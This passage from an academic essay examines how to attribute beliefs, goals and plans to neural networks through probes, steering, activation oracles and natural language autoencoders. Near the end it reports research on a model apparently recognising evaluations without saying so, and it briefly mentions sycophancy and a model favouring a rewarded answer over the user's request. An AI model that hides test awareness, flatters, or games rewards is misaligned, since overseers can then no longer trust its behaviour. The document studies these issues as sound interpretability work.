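where logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)). The threshold τ comes from the instructions, α is a general tendency to act and β measures how sharply the model's choices depend on the threshold. Suppose z is 0.6, α is 0 and β is 4. If the instructions say to test any patient whose chance of disease is above one third, the model will order the test with a probability of 0.99. If they say two thirds, the probability falls to 0.24. The supposed belief is the same in both cases, and only what the model is trying to achieve has changed.

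For the most capable models, a hidden number z inferred from some answers ranked the remaining answers correctly in 80% to 95% of comparisons. It also predicted well when the subject was new or the stakes came in an unfamiliar form, such as betting odds instead of a threshold. Predictions were much worse for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement, which is evidence against separate attitudes behind the stated probabilities and the decisions.

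This is good evidence of belief by Dennett's standard, which depends only on how well the attribution predicts behaviour. But Smolin and Wilder inferred z from outputs, so they haven't identified a vehicle. Someone could check whether the reading along a truth direction tracks z across cases, and whether changing that reading alters all 16 answers as the formula predicts. The belief may also belong to a particular conversation rather than to the model in general, because Smolin and Wilder found that it changed meaningfully as a model reasoned.

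### Goals and triggers

The danger with goals is mistaking a state that merely triggers a behaviour for one that represents a goal. Ward's test is whether the state could bring about its outcome through different behaviours. For example, a robot's state passes if it gets the hand to the cup whatever is in the way. Ward also requires the state's causal contribution to the outcome to be specific.

"Specific" means roughly that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. The states of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced help them throw a ball, but those states don't represent throwing, because they also contribute to nearly everything else the person does. "Could" matters because a state may always have led to the same movement only because nothing got in the way.

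One objection is that even small differences can be counted as different behaviours. If beating 80 times a minute and 90 times a minute are different behaviours, then the heart circulates blood in several ways and would count as representing that outcome. Ward offers two replies. The purpose of the explanation might decide which differences matter, or two behaviours might count as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. Neither reply is fully worked out. The problem is acute for language models because they hardly ever write the same thing in two conversations, so almost any direction would seem to produce its outcome through different behaviours. A more demanding test is to block one way of reaching the outcome and see whether the system finds another.

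### Plans in a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned to play by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or method of planning.

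The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it, if either ever happens. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the board itself. Together, their predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before moving.

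This could all be prediction. The correct answers for the probes came from what the player later did, so a state that merely forecast its moves would have served just as well. The researchers therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, where the player normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector pointing along the long route to one square at its start. An attempt succeeded if the player then solved the level the long way. These are the success rates, in per cent, for the probes' vectors and for random vectors of similar size:

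| Layer | Player's route, probe | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors' results varied widely, but the contrast is clear, especially in the third layer. When the state and the player's usual behaviour disagreed, the behaviour changed to fit the state, which is the direction of fit of the shopper's list.

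A probe may read a state as "a box will leave this square to the right". This state is correct as a forecast, or fulfilled as part of a plan, if the next box to leave the square goes right. Since the conditions of satisfaction are the same either way, the reason to call it a plan is the intervention. There is also a good case that it passes Ward's test, because the player must get to the left of a box to push it right, and the moves this takes depend on where the player and the walls are.

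Bush and colleagues also show cases where the network seems to plan an obvious route, detect that it is blocked and replace it. This revision doesn't show that the state is belief-like, because people revise goals as well as beliefs in response to facts. A shopper who crosses out "butter" because the shop has none hasn't turned his shopping list into a record of what he bought.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

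A language model writing a rhyming couplet could plan, by choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it, or improvise, by choosing each word in turn until a rhyme is due (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, 2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

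Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" and led up to it with different words. The "rabbit" features had also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". In 25 other poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

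The goal is fulfilled if the line ends in "rabbit", though this condition may be too narrow, since one of the sample lines for "rabbit" is "Soft and slow like a timid hare." That line doesn't fulfil the goal if the state represents a word, but it comes close if the state represents a kind of animal. The disjunction problem therefore affects goals as well as beliefs.

The "green" feature is also active in ordinary text that contains the word "green", and even in misspellings of it. In the carrot poem, changing the planning features made a difference only at the line break. The same feature can therefore help to record a word the model has read or to plan one it will write, depending on where in the text it is active and what later layers do with it. A label such as "green" describes the feature's content at best, and doesn't specify whether the state is belief-like or goal-like.

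*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for a plan. An internal state must cause the model to produce a particular word later, and must also cause it to write a context that suits that word. The first condition alone would count too many states as plans. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already have a state for "Austin", and that state may lead it to write "Austin" two words later. But the model would have written "is" in between anyway, so the state didn't shape the context. The second condition serves much the same purpose as Ward's, because a state that shapes whatever words lead up to the outcome does more than trigger a single word.

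They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where a model had failed to choose it. Freezing all the other features made these effects much weaker, so the "accountant" features work partly through other features that choose the article.

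It is still unclear how common longer plans are. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models completed more than half of their couplets with a rhyme and often identified a rhyme in advance, but seldom planned far ahead. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that, across 8,640 lines, the line break had no influence on the rhyme in several small open models, and that these models choose the rhyme only when they write it. But *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, the smallest of which has a billion parameters.

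Some of this disagreement may come from the methods, since steering can show what a model is able to do without showing what it normally does. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between places where a probe can read the coming rhyme and places where swapping in the state from another poem changes that rhyme. Swapping is the better test of a plan. When *Planning or Improvisation?* tried a test without steering, it still found no sign of a plan at the line break.

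### Whether predicting the next word describes or directs

Some states seem to be both belief-like and goal-like. A honeybee's dance indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there. Ruth Millikan named such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations in 1995, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The state from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities looks like another example, because it forecasts how a text will continue and determines what the model writes.

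The descriptive half is plausible for a model in pre-training, because when the model predicts the text poorly, the training program adjusts the weights, not the text.

The claim that the state is directive is harder to defend. When the model writes, a separate program draws a token at random according to the probabilities. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.9, the program will draw something else one time in ten, and when it does, nothing has disobeyed the state or left it unfulfilled. By Ward's standard the state is only a trigger anyway, since it can bring about the word "Sydney" in just one way. Some philosophers who study signalling hold the opposite view, that a signal is more directive the more tightly it is tied to a single response. Ward answers that they assume the signal is a representation and ask only what kind it is. That seems right, because if a tight tie to one response were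 enough to make something a directive representation, the heart's beating would count as an instruction to the blood.

Training on human ratings rewards answers that score well rather than accurate forecasts of a text. After this training, there is less reason to count the final state as a forecast, but it is still only a trigger.

The "rabbit" features are better candidates for having both directions of fit, and an experiment could test for each. Suppose the model is reading someone else's couplet, and halfway through the second line it becomes clear that the line won't end in "rabbit". If the features fade, they were working as a forecast. Now suppose the model is writing, and the researcher inserts a few words that make "rabbit" awkward to reach. If the features stay active and the model still gets to "rabbit", they were working as a goal. A feature that did both would be a pushmi-pullyu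 representation, or would at least switch between the two roles.

### Shea on coherence and agency

A system may have several goal-like states, and they can conflict. Shea's *Representation and Agency* gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants to eat and also wants their friends' respect. Holding back at one moment and gorging the next would undermine both aims. However good the person is at working out how to achieve either aim, they also need a fairly stable way of weighing the two.

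According to Shea's longer paper, *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), AI researchers often take agency to be just the capacity to pursue and achieve goals. Those who attribute goals from behaviour get some coherence automatically, since they can't find a goal unless the behaviour forms a pattern. Smolin and Wilder's method works this way for beliefs, because no single number will predict an incoherent model's answers. A realist who looks for internal states can find them one at a time, and nothing guarantees that they fit together. Shea argues that realist accounts of agency should therefore also require an agent to have mechanisms that keep its representations and behaviour reasonably coherent. This requirement matters more as a system gets better at pursuing goals, because it also gets more ways to undermine its own goals.

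This condition applies to agents, not to the content of each state, and agents can meet it to different degrees. People are often incoherent but are still agents, and a directive state could have content in a system that is hardly an agent. Still, the condition limits what we can infer from a single state. Sprevak and Fallon take Shea's argument to suggest that realists should perhaps attribute representations to an agent all together instead of one by one.

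The "rabbit" state is evidence of a goal for how one line should end. It doesn't show that the model has any lasting interest in rabbits, and in 30% of the poems something else in the network overrode the injected word. There is stronger evidence that the Sokoban player has a goal of its own. It has to coordinate its routes for different boxes to solve the level, and the researchers show it changing which box it will push to which target. This is the kind of adjustment Shea has in mind, though it occurs only within one game.

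Suppose a researcher finds a state that leads a chatbot to seek its user's approval. Before calling approval the chatbot's goal, the researcher would need to know what the chatbot does when approval conflicts with accuracy or with the developer's instructions, and whether it makes the same trade-off when the wording changes. It would also help to suppress the state. If the chatbot still sought approval by other means, other states must have been contributing to that behavior, and removing the one the researcher found would not remove the goal.

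## Turning internal states into sentences a person can check

A researcher who finds a state that leads a chatbot to seek approval might label it "approval". Nobody can check that label, because a single word is neither true nor false. The state might represent that the user approves, that the user would approve of a certain answer, or that approval is something to aim for. A claim about what the state represents has to be a sentence, and several recent methods produce such sentences automatically.

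### Propositional interpretability and thought logging

Chalmers uses the term propositional interpretability for explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. Most current work recovers only concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An explanation also has to identify the system's attitude to the proposition, since a system that predicts a war is very different from one that aims to start it.

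The long-term goal is thought logging, in which a separate system would take a neural network's weights and activations, along with relevant facts about the network's surroundings, and output a running list of the network's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A full log may be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the currently active attitudes, or the most significant ones. An ideal log would also record which attitudes led to which others.

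Chalmers finds that existing methods make only partial progress towards turning internal states into sentences a person can check. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower", restore the original activations at particular layers, and see which restorations bring back the answer "Paris". They can then edit the model to place the tower in Rome, and it will advise people to fly there to see it. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is. Like probing, causal tracing handles only one fact at a time.

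Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance, but they mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions. Some of the labels given to their features may describe the model's behavior rather than anything it represents. For example, a "sycophancy" feature is active when a model flatters its user, but a model can flatter without representing flattery, just as a person can be shy without thinking about shyness. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but these often misstate why the model gave its answer and probably leave out a great deal.

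It is also unclear how features combine into propositions. A plain sum of features for "Greg", "Maria", "Italy" and "France" would not record who lives where, just as a sum for a red square and a blue circle would not record which shape is red. Chalmers describes work from 2024 by Feng and colleagues, who found that when a model binds two vectors, the vectors share values in a particular part of the activation space. The researchers used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to match them, and could then write out "Greg lives in Italy". This recovers a structured proposition, but only in small invented worlds where the researchers already know what kind of fact to look for.

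### Automatic labels for features

In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated the labelling of neurons in the language model GPT-2, and others later applied the procedure to the features of sparse autoencoders. A language model writes a label from the passages in which a feature is most active, and the label's score measures how well it predicts the feature's activity in other text. The score can't distinguish a label that captures what a feature does from one that captures something correlated with it. The OpenAI researchers pointed out this limitation, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) stresses it.

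Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 1,000 passages. All 100 contain an apology, 97 of them also break bad news, and the other 900 passages do neither. The label "apology" correctly predicts whether the feature is active in all 1,000 passages, and "bad news" does so in 997. Such a small difference is weak evidence that "apology" is the better label, especially as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the labelling pipeline. Passages that break bad news without apologising would distinguish the labels much better than another thousand ordinary ones.

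### Models that answer questions about activations

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used Patchscopes, which turns hidden states into words by copying the states into another prompt and needs no extra training. LatentQA trains one model to answer questions about a conversation from a second model's activations. To make the training data, researchers give the second model an instruction, such as to bring quantum mechanics into its next reply, and record its activations from the conversation. Because they know the instruction, they can write questions about the conversation and correct answers for the first model to learn.

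Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added training on yes-or-no classification questions and on predicting the text around an activation, and found that more varied training consistently improved the results. In one test, they used a model trained to play Taboo, in which it had to make the user guess the word "tree" without writing it. From that model's activations, the oracle reported both the aim of the game and the secret word.

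An oracle's answers depend on how the question is asked. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it invented a rationale about memorable brand names. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can also use the question itself, rather than the activation, to produce a plausible but false answer.

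### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method needs neither questions nor known answers. It uses two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector h in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a few short snippets of text about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and computes a vector ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser when ĥ is close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring the two closer. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

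FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8, while a penalty kept the verbaliser close to its earlier style.

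Some descriptions led to discoveries that the researchers could check by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This suggested a fault in the training data, and the researchers then found training examples with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language.

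Editing a description can also change the model's output. For the couplet about the carrot, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house".

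In another test, a user asked for an odd number but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions increased odd answers more than a random vector did. This is better evidence than the couplet because the edited word doesn't appear in the output. But it doesn't show that the model had a belief about rewards, because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the edit could have the same effect by changing a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards even numbers.

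### Whether the descriptions add anything to the text

An activation vector carries a lot of information about the text that produced it, so a reader could recover much of that text and answer from its own general knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion. The answer would be correct, but it would reveal little about the model under study.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers given a model's activations answer factual questions better than a model given only the text. They used six kinds of question, such as which currency a country uses. A reader trained on LatentQA averaged 0.64 when given activations from a Llama model. An ordinary copy of Llama given only the original text and the question also averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38.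 For a Ministral model, using the text alone scored higher than the trained reader (0.68 against 0.61). Success on these questions therefore can't show that a reader got anything from the activations beyond what was in the text.

Li and colleagues then trained the model under study on facts that the trained reader had not been trained on. When the facts fitted stereotypes about people's names, the reader got the person's country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the names, it was right only 3% of the time, so its earlier answers had mostly come from the names. With wholly invented people and attributes, both the trained reader and Patchscopes scored 0.00 on every question.

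The reverse test is more worrying. Li and colleagues trained a reader on facts about invented people, then gave it activations from a model that had not been trained on those facts. Its accuracy, averaged over the six attributes, was 0.27, compared with 0.24 when the other model had been trained on them too. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing may account for much of both scores. But if the reader were using information from the other model, it should have scored higher when that model had been trained on the facts.

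These experiments used models with eight billion parameters and did not test natural language autoencoders. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides contrary evidence. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text itself.

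The information must be in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. But Qwen's activations seem to carry it in a form that Qwen can't report when asked. Alternatively, the verbaliser may have learned during its own training to infer such traits from whatever text it could recover. One could test this by giving a text-only copy of Qwen similar extra training and checking whether it became as accurate as the verbaliser.

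A description might also be useful because it explains the model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this by changing prompts and measuring the effect. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A separate model then predicted which prompt changes would affect the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or labelled sparse features than with the transcript alone.

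The outputs of these tools usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. A description can omit this connection and still be accurate, because a state can represent parameter names without representing that they will cause a mistake. Experiments are therefore still needed to find out what a state does.

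### Exact sentences and inexact states

All these methods can fail in the same way, by producing a sentence more specific than the state it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that, for a passage about a historical dynasty, a description may falsely claim that the passage mentions a particular king. The model may have misrepresented the passage, or its state may have been about the dynasty in general and the verbaliser added the king because it had to write a sentence, in which case only the description is false. To find out which happened, a researcher could check whether the model goes on to write as if the passage had named that king.

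This mismatch would explain why broad claims are true more often than specific ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports that, in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations, 64% of claims about the text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about a particular entity and 24% of claims about a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes instead of individual claims. This is more careful than Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text".

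A false description can still allow accurate reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tests this by first training one autoencoder on deliberately false summaries. For example, the summary of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles might place the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages. After reinforcement learning, this autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one that started with ordinary summaries, although 99.3% of its claims were false or implausible. Most of the ordinary autoencoder's claims were also wrong, and the share that were right fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

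This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. These experiments used a small model. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produced far more true claims but had a lower FVE of 0.61.

Šekrst and Geld illustrate the problem with an invented description of a state. It lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not make the reconstruction much worse. An accurate reconstruction would then show that the description identifies the state, but not that it is right about what the state does.

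Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims during the last 50 rounds of training, and the claims that could be checked against the text became substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A vaguer claim is more likely to be true, so the reward can favor it whether or not it describes the state better.

The problem is most serious when nobody can check the description against a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They found them in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate in evaluations fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and it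 rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but point out that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would give the same results. The two interpretations differ when a student pastes in a multiple-choice question and explains that it is homework. The prompt still looks like a benchmark question, but the explanation gives the model a good reason not to conclude that someone is testing it.

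### Comparing rival contents

Questions like this call for a comparison between a proposed content and its rivals. A researcher can make one in five steps:

1. Name the vehicle, including the model, the layer, the position in the text and the range of values that count as active.
2. Write the proposed content as a sentence, along with at least one broader and one narrower rival.
3. Find inputs on which the candidates predict different activity.
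4. Intervene, and check whether the output changes as one candidate predicts and the others don't.
5. Report the best-supported content and whatever the tests leave undecided.

For the second and third steps, it may be better to score a fixed list of candidates than to ask a model for free text. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this for concepts of several words, and checks that the ranking changes when a different activation replaces the original. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment that is a good template for the fourth step. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the features had stood for "a large American state", the swap wouldn't have had that effect.

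The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet can serve as a worked example. The vehicle is one direction in the residual stream at a middle layer. Chalmers notes that the largest autoencoder in that study had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. The proposed content is "this is about the Golden Gate Bridge". A broader rival is "this is about a famous suspension bridge", and a narrower one is "this names or shows the Golden Gate Bridge". They predict different activity:

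| Input | Proposed content | Broader rival | Narrower rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caption naming the Golden Gate Bridge | High | High | High |
| A caption naming the Brooklyn Bridge | Low | High | Low |
| "The orange suspension bridge just north of San Francisco" | High | High | Low |

The first input can't separate the candidates, but a label based on the most active passages would rest largely on inputs of that kind. The feature's highest values are all for the Golden Gate Bridge, which counts against the broader rival, but Chalmers points out that other bridges can also activate the feature. Their weaker activity might be a mistake, interference from overlapping directions, or a measure of how similar another bridge is. A researcher could remove this activity from passages about the Brooklyn Bridge. If the output changed no more than when a random direction was removed, then later layers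 probably don't use the weak activity, and calling it a mistake about which bridge the passage concerns would be misleading.

A researcher could then raise the feature to a value it often takes, unlike in the experiment that made the model claim to be the bridge. For example, they could raise it at the word "bridge" in the prompt "We drove across the bridge at noon. The bridge is in the city of". If the proposed content is right, "San Francisco" should become much more likely, while the broader rival gives no reason to expect that city rather than New York.

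This intervention doesn't rule out the narrower interpretation. Suppose the feature stays low for the description that doesn't name the bridge, but raising it makes the model retrieve the bridge's city and colour. The inputs that activate the feature would then support the narrower interpretation, while the way later layers use it would support the proposed one. Neander and Millikan disagree about the frog for the same reason, and further measurements wouldn't decide between them.

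The researcher could then report that high values along this direction indicate the Golden Gate Bridge rather than famous bridges in general, and that later layers use these values to recall facts about the bridge. The researcher could add that it is undecided whether the values represent the bridge itself or a mention or picture of it. Saying that the model believes the bridge is in San Francisco would require further evidence that the model binds the bridge to the city and treats the resulting proposition as true.
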